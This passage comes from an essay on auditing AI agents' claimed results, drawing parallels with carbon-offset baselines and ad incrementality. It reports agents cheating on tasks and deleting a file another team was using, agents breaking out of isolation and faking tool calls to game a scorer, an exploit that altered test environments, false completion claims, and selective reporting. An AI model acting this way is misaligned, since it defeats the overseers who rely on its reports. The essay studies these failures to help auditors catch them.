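| TB-Science | 39 | 3 (8%) | Accepts a corrupted output |

Most of the faults favoured the agent. On 23 of the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing would get full marks. Advani's airline results come from the same benchmark, so some conversations counted there as real successes may have been false ones, and the true rate of false success may be higher than reported.

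Faulty graders can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 142 tasks from three benchmarks for simulated robots and confirmed 61 defects in the success checkers of 49 tasks. Forty let incomplete work pass, and 21 rejected work that met the instruction. One checker tested the command sent to the robot's gripper instead of whether the gripper had let go. It recorded a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the robot was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

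Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same robot runs. Success rates fell by up to 3.9 percentage points on two of the benchmarks and rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points on the third. The ranking of the robots' control models didn't change. A third of the tasks had a faulty checker, but the robots didn't often get into the situations where the fault mattered. Some errors were large, though. One model's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the gripper had often stopped above the bell without touching it.

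A grader can pass an audit like this and still measure less than the buyer wants. Zhang and colleagues also tested 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software with automated tests for each fix. On 138 of them, the tests consistently rejected both an empty attempt and, where the researchers could build one, a correct fix with a line missing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked them to decide whether to merge each change as they normally would, without telling them who had written it.

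The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from untidy code to failure to fix the fault.

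METR doesn't take this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. But passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer are different outcomes, and a contract for repairs has to specify which one it pays for.

Agents can also exploit a weak grader deliberately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company in December 2026, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's count of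 cheating includes more than tampering with the scorer. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because rates vary so much between models, an auditor can't apply one model's record to another, and should repeat the check whenever a supplier changes the model behind its agent.

### When silence counts as a resolution

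Customer service has no automated tests, so a supplier that charges per resolved enquiry has to define "resolved" in words. In 2025, Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counted a resolution when the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so customers didn't have to confirm that their enquiry was resolved. Zendesk, a competitor, waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours and then had a language model assess it.

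A supplier that charged only for confirmed resolutions would lose money on good work, because satisfied customers often say nothing. But customers who give up also say nothing, so the log doesn't show which silent customers got help. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 enquiries, 200 customers confirm the answer and 800 say nothing. If a quarter of the silent customers gave up, the agent resolved only 800 enquiries, but the supplier charges for 1,000. A waiting period catches customers who come back in time, but not those who ring the call centre or shop elsewhere. A model that reads the transcript may be misled by the same confident closing message that misled Advani's judges.

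The buyer can ask the supplier to report confirmed and assumed resolutions separately. The auditor can then check the confirmed ones lightly and spend most of the effort on the customers who didn't respond.

### Three checks on a claim

The auditor first checks the end state of whatever the agent was supposed to change, such as the refund ledger or the repaired program, through access that the agent doesn't control. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend going by the end state when it conflicts with the transcript, because the transcript is the easiest evidence to fake.

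If a program does this check, the auditor should first test the program with an empty attempt, a near-miss and a correct result in an unusual form. The third test matters most when an AI system wrote the program. Zhang and colleagues had models write grading programs from the task description alone, and these mainly erred by rejecting good work. On Terminal-Bench, the grading programs from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The program also has to run where the agent can't alter it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could alter.

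Some work leaves little trace in the end state. A security review that finds nothing, for example, looks the same whether the agent read every file or none. To check such work, the auditor compares each statement in the agent's report with a log of the files it opened and the tests it ran. The log serves the same purpose as a meter fitted to a cookstove, but it is easier to set up because the software that runs the agent can record every action as it happens.

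The log has to come from that software, not from the agent. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents had expected the scorer to read their transcripts.

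Evaluators need software to search long logs, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), encourages them to use it to look for cheating. When NIST searched old benchmark runs this way, people confirmed every successful case of cheating that the agency reported, but it warns that its tool may have missed others.

For the third check, the auditor draws a random sample of claims after the agent has reported them, and people redo the work or ask the customer. This is slow, but it can reveal errors that the other checks share with the claim, such as a poor definition of "resolved". Suppose the retailer phones 200 customers, chosen at random from the 8,000 whose enquiries the agent closed, and 30 still have their problem. The best estimate is that 15% of the claims are false, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%. That means the agent resolved about 6,800 enquiries, probably between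 6,350 and 7,150. If a sample of 100 contains no false claims, the rate among all claims could still be as high as 3%.

The sample has to be random. A detector like Advani's is good for finding false claims to correct, but it picks out claims that look suspicious, so the flagged claims alone can't be used to estimate how many of the rest are false.

### What automated checks have achieved

Some developers build the check into the agent. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the agent can't end a task by declaring it done; a separate verifier first has to find evidence that the requirements are met. With this framework, one small model's success rate on desktop computer tasks rose from 27.0% to 46.9%. But the framework also changed how the model planned and tracked its work, so the verifier may account for only part of the gain.

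*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often its agent, an app on an Android phone, falsely claimed to have finished a task. When the agent claims to have finished, a second model audits the claim by comparing the task with the current screen, the last screen of every other app the agent used, and a record of any steps the agent repeated. Without the audit, the agent claimed to have completed 112 of 116 tasks, and 9 of those claims (8.0%) were false. With the audit, in three trials of the same tasks, 16 of the 299 accepted claims (5.4%) were false.

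That is a reduction of a third, but the number of cases is small. Even if the audit had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in three. The audit rejected 61 claims over the three trials, after which the agent solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. The audit probably also rejected a good deal of finished work, because it rejected about 20 claims per trial, while the agent made only nine false claims in the trial without the audit.

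Better evidence made a clearer difference in one of Ying and colleagues' everyday tasks, hiding every listing marked as sold in a shopping app. The agent hid one of six and claimed to have finished. The audit accepted the claim because the other five were too far down the list to appear on the final screen. The developers then had the phone record each item the agent handled and whether it had reached the end of the list. With that record available to the audit, the agent completed the task in all five runs.

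## Estimating what would have happened without the agent

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the retailer's agent really did close 8,000 enquiries without staff. Many of those customers might have found their answer anyway, so the auditor now has to estimate the additional effect:

additional effect = outcome with the agent − outcome without the agent

Advertisers have long had the same problem, because some people who see an ad would have bought anyway. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies TikTok's own advertising for new users. It calls the additional effect "lift" and the share of credited results that would have happened anyway the "cannibalisation rate". For the retailer, the lift is 1,000 and the cannibalisation rate is 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 87.5%. If the rate is *C*, the over-crediting ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *C*), which is 8 here.

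### Choosing the comparison

Without the agent, the retailer might have assigned staff to answer every enquiry, offered no help, kept its old help page, or bought a better search box for that page. In the invented figures below, any enquiry that doesn't close by itself goes to staff, who spend six minutes on it.

| What the retailer has instead of the agent | Closed without staff | Added by the agent | Staff time saved |
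|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer every enquiry | 0 | 8,000 | 800 hours |
| No help page | 500 | 7,500 | 750 hours |
| The help page as it was | 7,000 | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| The help page with better search | 7,600 | 400 | 40 hours |

The agent did the same work in every row. A retailer deciding whether to switch the agent off should compare it with the old help page, because the retailer would go back to that page. If the retailer could buy better search for less than the agent costs, it should use the last row. A supplier would probably prefer the first row, but the agent saved 800 hours only if the retailer would otherwise have paid staff to answer all 8,000 enquiries.

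An agent that does better than nothing can also do worse than a person. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Similarly, in Marketecture Live's *Meta Advantage+ & Incrementality*, an industry talk about 640 tests, Meta's ads had a strong effect overall, but its automated campaigns did not consistently beat campaigns set up by hand. Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max* explains how advertisers can measure what its automated campaigns add to the ones they already run, which is a stricter comparison than no advertising.

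### Random holdouts

A holdout is a group of cases, chosen at random, that the company handles without the agent. Suppose the retailer randomly picks 1,000 of 10,000 customers and gives them only the old help page and the staff. In the holdout, 700 enquiries (70%) close without staff, compared with 7,200 (80%) of the other 9,000. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 13. Over 10,000 enquiries, the agent adds about 1,000 closures without staff, probably between 700 and 1,300. With a holdout of only 100 customers, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points, which is too wide to be much use.

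The method assumes that the draw is random and that the agent doesn't affect the held-out customers. If some of them reach the agent through the retailer's app, the two groups become more alike and the effect looks too small. The auditor should count every customer in the group they were drawn into, even those who never used the agent, because those who choose to use it may have easier problems. To check for errors, the auditor compares the groups on something the agent can't have changed, such as last year's orders. A difference too large to be chance means the draw wasn't random or one group has lost cases.

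The comparison should count everything that happened to each group, not only what the agent's software recorded. For sales, *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) recommends comparing total purchases between groups, wherever the customers bought. It also notes that experiments take engineering work and have an opportunity cost, so advertisers won't run one for every campaign. For the retailer, the opportunity cost is about 100 extra enquiries for staff, or ten hours of work. The paper recommends building random assignment into normal operations, so that evidence accumulates without a special project each time. A company could do this in the software that routes its enquiries.

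Advertising has the longest record of checking credited results this way. An early case was eBay's experiment with paid search ads, which Blake, Nosko and Tadelis published in 2015. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that some people who click ads would have arrived through unpaid links anyway. For example, someone who searches for a shop by name will usually find it even if the shop hasn't bought the ad at the top of the page.

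At TikTok, Li and colleagues compared the new users credited to ads with the lift measured in randomised experiments. In the eight comparisons they report in detail, from two markets, the credited number was 2.8 to 4.3 times the lift (an excess of 179% to 334%), about the same over-crediting ratio as for a typical forest project. The researchers chose these eight as representative and report that the other comparisons follow the same pattern. The software credited ads with users who were coming anyway, so the error arose without anyone forecasting a baseline.

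TikTok still needed a daily number, and experiments are too slow and expensive to supply one. So the team used past experiments to learn how the credited number related to the lift, and used that relationship to correct the daily figures. The correction removed 91% of the error when tested on later experiments. The retailer could do the same by running a holdout for two weeks every quarter and using the result to correct its log in between. This only works while conditions stay similar. A new product or a rewritten help page would change the relationship, and the retailer would need a new holdout.

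### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

A holdout is harder to run when the people in it know what they are missing, as METR found in two trials with software developers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the first trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. They measured the effect as

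*S* = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

so a value of −50% would mean that allowing AI halved the time. Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting one task into three. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which can go up without anyone getting more done.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

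The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it didn't measure the effect of current agents. Even at the time, the result might not have held in other settings. One reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that effects differ between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeated trials could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether a tool saved them time, even just after using it, so an auditor shouldn't accept a user's estimate of hours saved as a measurement.

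The second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the trial hadn't given a reliable answer. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. More developers than before had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

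Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, or 38% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomised trial will show a saving of just 10%, because it leaves out the tasks where AI helps most.

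METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though we don't know by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups and estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in the trial overall. The same problem may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

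This is a reason for a company to start a holdout early, before staff come to depend on the agent. Customers are also easier to randomise than staff, since they don't choose which enquiries enter the experiment and often don't know about it.

### When a holdout isn't possible

If a company won't permanently withhold the agent from some cases, it can still choose at random who gets it first. In a staggered rollout, the retailer might give the agent to one of its twelve national shops each month, in random order. Suppose the share of enquiries closed without staff rises from 70% to 82% in the shop that gets the agent in March. In the shops still waiting, it rises from 70% to 73%, because the retailer has rewritten its delivery emails. The agent's effect is then 12 − 3 = 9 points.

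A staggered rollout only delays the agent's arrival in some shops, but it gives less precise answers because there are only twelve shops to compare, however many customers each has. It assumes that the shops' results would have changed in the same way without the agent. This assumption can easily fail if the order isn't random, since managers tend to start with the shop that is most enthusiastic or best organised. The warning sign is that the shops' results were already diverging before the agent arrived. The auditor should also compare only with shops that are still waiting for the agent, because one that switched in January may still be improving as its staff learn to use it. This comparison is no longer possible once every shop has the agent.

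Matching, as in the forest studies, means looking for cases that the agent didn't handle but that resemble the ones it did, so the auditor doesn't need to run an experiment. Synthetic control does the same for a whole shop or department. Matching often takes little extra work because the data are already in the company's logs, but it assumes that the logs contain everything that affected both who got the agent and how the case ended.

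Advertising offers an unusually good test of that assumption. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised experiments at Facebook without using the control groups. They compared people who had seen each ad with people who had been eligible but hadn't seen it, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. One method grouped people by their predicted chance of seeing the ad, and the other used double machine learning, a newer way to adjust for the same characteristics. The table shows each approach's median estimate of the increase caused by the ads.

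| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the median estimate was about 13 times the experimental one with matching and nearly five times with the newer method. Facebook's systems chose whom to show each ad partly by predicting who would respond, and Facebook didn't store all the data behind those choices. The people who saw an ad were therefore already more likely to buy, in ways that even 5,000 characteristics didn't capture.

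Many companies similarly use software to send simple enquiries to the agent and difficult ones to staff. Matching the agent's enquiries with staff enquiries of the same topic and length would then probably make the agent look better than it is. A company can reduce this problem by storing all the data its routing software used, which the ad platform didn't do. The best way to remove the remaining doubt is to run a holdout once and see whether matching gives the same result, which nobody can do for most forest projects.

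A before-and-after comparison is the weakest of these methods and usually takes the least work. It assumes that nothing else changed when the agent was introduced. Brazil's forest projects made much the same mistake and took credit for the government's success in slowing deforestation. An auditor can look for signs of this mistake by checking whether the improvement began before the agent was introduced, and whether the result changes a lot when different dates or measures are used.

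Sometimes there is little to go on besides a before-and-after comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, an AI company whose research can't be rerun without AI. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That attribution requires more than a before-and-after comparison, and outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic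 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Running the same task again

Unlike forest researchers, a company can restore a database or a software project to the state it was in before the agent began. It can then give the same task to an alternative, such as an older model, a simple script or a person.

Suppose an agent repairs 150 of 200 software faults, and an older agent, starting from the same code, repairs 120. The newer agent adds 30 repairs. The auditor finds 35 faults that only the newer agent repaired and 5 that only the older one did. Because both agents attempted the same faults, differences in difficulty cancel out, and the 95% confidence interval is about 18 to 42 extra repairs. If each agent had worked on its own random set of 200 faults, the same success rates would have given an interval of about 12 to 48. An agent's results can vary between runs, so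 it is better to run each agent several times and average the results.

METR tried a version of this with people in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design avoids the refusals of the earlier trial because all participants use AI and none choose the task. But it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one on one task, so a company deciding whether to use AI at all would need a different comparison.

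Reruns can mislead when the world has changed since the original run. The older agent may find the finished repair online and copy it, which would make the newer agent seem to add nothing. Conversations are harder to rerun than code because a customer's second message depends on the answer to the first. The auditor can simulate the customer, but then the result depends on how realistic that simulation is.

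People also adapt to having an agent. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the retailer stops updating its help page once the agent arrives, the page will be much worse a year later, and a comparison made then will show a larger effect for the agent. That larger figure is correct for deciding whether to switch the agent off tomorrow, but it overstates how much the retailer gained by buying it.

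An agent can also change which tasks people do. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Suppose the dashboard takes one hour to build with AI and would take ten by hand. Repeating the task by hand would show nine hours saved, but without AI the researcher might never have built the dashboard, and it may be worth only an hour's work. METR therefore distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, which can differ a lot.

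The same problem affects attempts to estimate time saved from an agent's logs. METR (2026) had a model read the coding transcripts of seven METR staff and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR concluded that this method probably overstates the time saved, because the transcripts leave out work that people did without AI and because specialists do their own tasks faster than the average engineer would. It also checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times.

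### When additionality matters

Measuring the additional effect takes time and money, and for some decisions it isn't worth it. Salzman and Weisbach point out in *The Additionality Double Standard* that governments rarely require proof of an additional effect for ordinary subsidies. The United States has helped finance about three million homes through a tax credit for low-income housing, and no developer has had to show that the homes wouldn't have been built anyway. Carbon offsets are unusual in requiring proof for each project.

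Many environmental lawyers told Salzman and Weisbach that offsets really are different from subsidies. A wasted subsidy loses money, they argued, but a company that buys a worthless offset also keeps polluting and breaks a promise. Salzman and Weisbach reply that the two differ mostly in how people describe them. A housing subsidy can also have a numerical target and benefit people who do harm. A developer who pushes poor tenants out of a neighbourhood might point to subsidised homes elsewhere as compensation, even if those homes would have been built anyway.

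They are right that the label doesn't matter, but their own examples suggest a real difference between uses. The important difference is whether someone does harm, or gives up a protection, because they believe the claim. If a law caps emissions at 100 tonnes and companies emit 105 because they bought five worthless offsets, the atmosphere is worse off than if the offsets had never existed. A subsidy for a home that would have been built anyway wastes money but doesn't remove a home. The subsidy starts to resemble an offset when the developer uses it to justify demolishing another home.

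Paying for an agent's results is usually more like an ordinary subsidy. If the retailer pays £1 for each closed enquiry, it spends £8,000 to save 100 hours of staff time, or £80 for each hour saved. That is probably a bad deal, but the retailer can't lose more than £8,000. It could accept some waste, or use another method that Salzman and Weisbach found in public programmes. For example, American regulators often make a developer who fills ten acres of wetland pay for 20 or 30 acres of new wetland, in case some of it fails. The retailer could pay for only a fraction of the closures.

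How much proof to demand also depends on how many results would have happened anyway. Salzman and Weisbach think offsets need some test of additionality because almost any forest could claim to be storing carbon, so worthless credits would swamp the market. Answering common customer enquiries raises a similar problem, since so many people can find the answer themselves. But if an agent repairs a software fault that has been open for two years with nobody working on it, the auditor can reasonably assume that the repair is additional. The fault's age is a rough substitute for proof and is much easier to check.

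Staffing decisions are more like offsets. Before the agent was introduced, 7,000 of the 10,000 customers used the help page and staff answered the other 3,000. Now staff answer 2,000, so their work has fallen by a third. A manager who cuts staff by 80% because the agent closes 80% of enquiries will have enough people to answer only 600 of those 2,000. The other 1,400 customers will have to wait or give up, and it may take months to hire and train replacements.

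Giving an agent more autonomy removes some of the protection that human supervision provides, so the company also needs to estimate what would have happened without the supervisors. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 refunds, reviewers correct 60 of them, and 5 wrong ones still go out. The recorded error rate is 0.5%, but it would have been 6.5% without the reviewers. The company can measure this safely by saving and scoring each refund as the agent prepared it, while reviewers continue to correct the refunds that go out.

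## Keeping the baseline out of the claimant's hands

A buyer who hasn't run a holdout often has to rely on a baseline that the supplier proposed. The supplier may have chosen it from several defensible ones, offered the agent only where the comparison was favourable, or caused some of the problems that the agent then solved. Carbon project developers have done the equivalent of all three, mostly within the rules.

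### Choosing among approved methods

Developers of the early REDD+ projects mostly used one of four methods that Verra had approved. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, tested how much the choice mattered. They took four projects, each based on a different method, and calculated seven new baselines for each by varying the method and the options within it. The table shows the forest loss, in hectares, that each baseline predicted from the start of the project to a date between 2017 and 2020.

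| Project | Official baseline | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 26,528 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 25 |
| Brazil | 4,547 | 363 | 8,713 | 24 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 66,896 (estimated) | 11,271 | 60,512 | 5.4 |
| Colombia | 8,735 | 931 | 3,166 | 3.4 |

On average, the highest baseline was more than 14 times the lowest. Of the 28 new baselines, 23 were below the official ones.

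In Brazil, the difference came mainly from maps of deforestation risk. Two of the methods forecast forest loss for a whole region and then assign it to the riskiest land first. Only the loss that falls inside the project counts towards its baseline. For the Brazilian project's first five years, one mapping algorithm put 8,713 hectares of loss inside the project, while another from the same software, used under the same method, put 320 there. In Peru, the second algorithm gave the higher figure, 11,853 hectares against 2,843. Neither algorithm always favours the developer, but a developer can run both and see which gives the higher baseline.

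The rules should have limited this choice by requiring developers to make several maps and use the most accurate one. Early versions of both methods required a map to score at least 40%, 60% or 80% on reproducing past clearing, depending on the landscape. Later versions lowered the threshold, and auditors accepted the scores below 12% described earlier. At that level, the test hardly distinguishes a good map from a bad one.

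West and colleagues measured how much freedom developers had in setting baselines, not whether they exploited it. The developers in Peru and Brazil could have claimed much higher baselines than they did. In Colombia, the official baseline was higher than all seven alternatives, including two that the researchers calculated with the project's own method. Over the first five years, those two were only 13% and 14% of the official figure. West and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to different data and unclear instructions. The Colombian project's method, for example, describes one kind of statistical model but gives the equations for another. A contract that names the method can therefore still allow very different baselines.

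Estimates of what AI adds also depend on the method. METR published its whole range of estimates for the speedup at Anthropic, but a supplier with the same data could choose to advertise only the highest, 2.9 times.

When software is meant to make calculations faster, the baseline is usually an older program, and someone has to choose which one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations of fluid flow better than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak version of the standard method for comparison. The programs in those papers weren't agents, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent that speeds up code. Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 6. If a programmer could have cut it to 9 seconds with a standard library and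 an hour's work, the agent's version is ten times as fast as the original but only 1.5 times as fast as the obvious alternative.

### Beating an average

A regulator can stop claimants from choosing their own baseline by setting one figure for everybody. California did this for the forest credits that companies there can use to meet legal limits on their emissions. Over-crediting continued because landowners still decided which forests to enrol.

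A landowner in California's forest offset programme earns most of the credits at the start, for the carbon the forest holds above a baseline. The baseline is the average amount the forest would hold over the next 100 years if it were logged. The owner writes the logging scenario, but the baseline can't fall below the regional average for similar forest. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89% of projects had set their baselines within 5% of that limit. In practice, the programme pays for the difference between the carbon in an owner's forest and the regional average.

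The averages combine forests that naturally hold very different amounts of carbon. In the Southern Cascades, mixed conifer forest holds 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre on the wet western side, and 120.6 and 100.6 in the two drier districts. The programme uses 121.8 for all three, so the owner of an ordinary 10,000-acre forest on the wet side can claim 28.7 tonnes per acre, or 287,000 tonnes before deductions, without changing anything. An owner whose forest is below the average gets no initial credits but doesn't owe any either, so the programme can issue too many credits even when the average is exactly right for the region.

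Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits by comparing each project with forests in the same region that had a similar mix of tree species. They had enough data for 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million initial credits. About 30.0 million of these, or 29%, were excess, with a 90% confidence interval from 20.5 to 38.6 million. That gives an over-crediting ratio of about 1.4. The true ratio may well be higher, because this calculation accepts every owner's statement that they would otherwise have logged down to the average.

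The errors didn't all favour landowners. Some projects on the northern Californian coast got too few credits because the programme compared their tanoak forests with an average for redwood and Douglas fir, which hold more carbon. In the most extreme error, a New Mexico project with mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled under a dry woodland category whose official average was zero. It earned 4.4 million credits, and Badgley and colleagues estimate that none were justified.

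An agent's supplier can benefit from an average in the same way. Suppose the retailer's staff spend six minutes on the average enquiry, but only two minutes on a question about delivery dates. If the agent answers 1,000 delivery questions, the supplier can use the average to claim a saving of 100 hours, when the retailer has saved about 33. A separate baseline for each type of enquiry removes most of this error, but the agent may still get the easier delivery questions.

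### Joining when the baseline is generous

Some newer programmes credit a whole state or country for reducing deforestation. The baseline is usually its own average annual forest loss over the previous five or six years, so the government can't pick a convenient reference area, though it can still decide whether and when to join.

Forest loss varies with crop prices, the weather and other factors. If a government joins after several bad years, it may earn credits simply because clearing returns to normal. A government that expects clearing to increase has a reason to stay out, even though its forests may need the money more.

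The forecasts are inaccurate enough that a country can gain by choosing when to register. Swinfield and colleagues note that in jurisdictions without a programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. According to Calyx Global, some programmes also let a country claim results from four or five years before it registered. The government can then check whether the baseline is generous before registering, because it already knows how much deforestation occurred in those years.

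Satellite records from all the eligible jurisdictions show that two simple measures predict over 30% of the errors in their baselines. Governments that used these measures to decide whether to join could earn millions of credits without any new policy. There is no systematic evidence so far that governments have done this. However, about half of the jurisdictions that joined had a temporary rise in clearing just before crediting began, perhaps because landowners wanted to clear their land before new restrictions arrived. If those years count towards the baseline, the rise inflates it even without manipulation by the government.

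### How honest errors become a bias

Suppose that many projects have no effect, and competent assessors estimate each project's effect without bias. The estimates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between −10 and 10. If every project joins the programme, the errors cancel and the average claimed effect is zero.

Now suppose a project joins only if its estimate is positive. To find the average claim, we multiply each positive value *x* by its density on the bell curve, *f*(*x*), and add up the results:

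∫ *x* *f*(*x*) d*x*, from 0 to infinity, = 10 ÷ √(2π) = 3.99

That sum covers only the half of the projects that join, so we divide it by one half. The average claim is 7.98, although none of the projects achieved anything.

Next, suppose every project joins, but each developer calculates four independent estimates and submits the highest. For the highest to equal *x*, one estimate has to equal *x* and the other three have to be lower. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an estimate is below *x*, the other three are all lower with probability *F*(*x*)³. Any of the four can be the highest, so its density is 4*f*(*x*)*F*(*x*)³, and the average claim is

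∫ *x* · 4*f*(*x*)*F*(*x*)³ d*x*, over all values of *x*, = 10.3

This integral has to be computed numerically, but a quick check is possible. Each estimate is below 10 with probability 0.841, so all four are below 10 with probability 0.841⁴, or almost exactly one half. The highest estimate is therefore above 10 in about half of the projects.

Real baselines for the same forest aren't independent, because developers build them from much of the same data. If all four baselines share half of their variance, choosing the highest adds 7.3 instead of 10.3.

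The two kinds of selection also differ when projects do have an effect. The table shows the average overstatement, still with a standard deviation of 10.

| True effect | Joining only if the estimate is positive | Submitting the highest of four estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 10.3 |

Selective joining does the most damage among projects that achieve little. It matters little when the true effect is large, because nearly every estimate is then positive. Choosing the highest estimate, by contrast, adds the same amount to every claim.

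This can happen without any developer lying, since each may believe that the highest estimate came from the best method. An auditor who repeats the submitted calculation will find it correct, because the bias comes from choosing which estimate to submit.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Running an AI model again costs much less than redrawing the baseline of a forest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

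Meta's versions differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead may have been real. Chatbot Arena also ranks models on conversation, not on work they complete as agents. But an agent's supplier can easily do the same by running several versions, or one version several times, and showing customers the best run.

An agent can make this selection itself if its task is to find a good result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write them up as research papers. They looked for four faults, including choosing what to report after seeing the test scores, and found several of them. These faults were much easier to detect from the systems' logs and code than from the finished papers.

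A supplier could correct for selection by disclosing the number of attempts, but a buyer can rarely verify that number. A better remedy is to choose the winning version first and then test it once on new cases. If the version won only by luck, its advantage will, on average, disappear in the new test. This works even if the supplier hid the earlier attempts, as long as the supplier had no access to the new cases and the buyer counts only the new result.

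### Producing waste in order to destroy it

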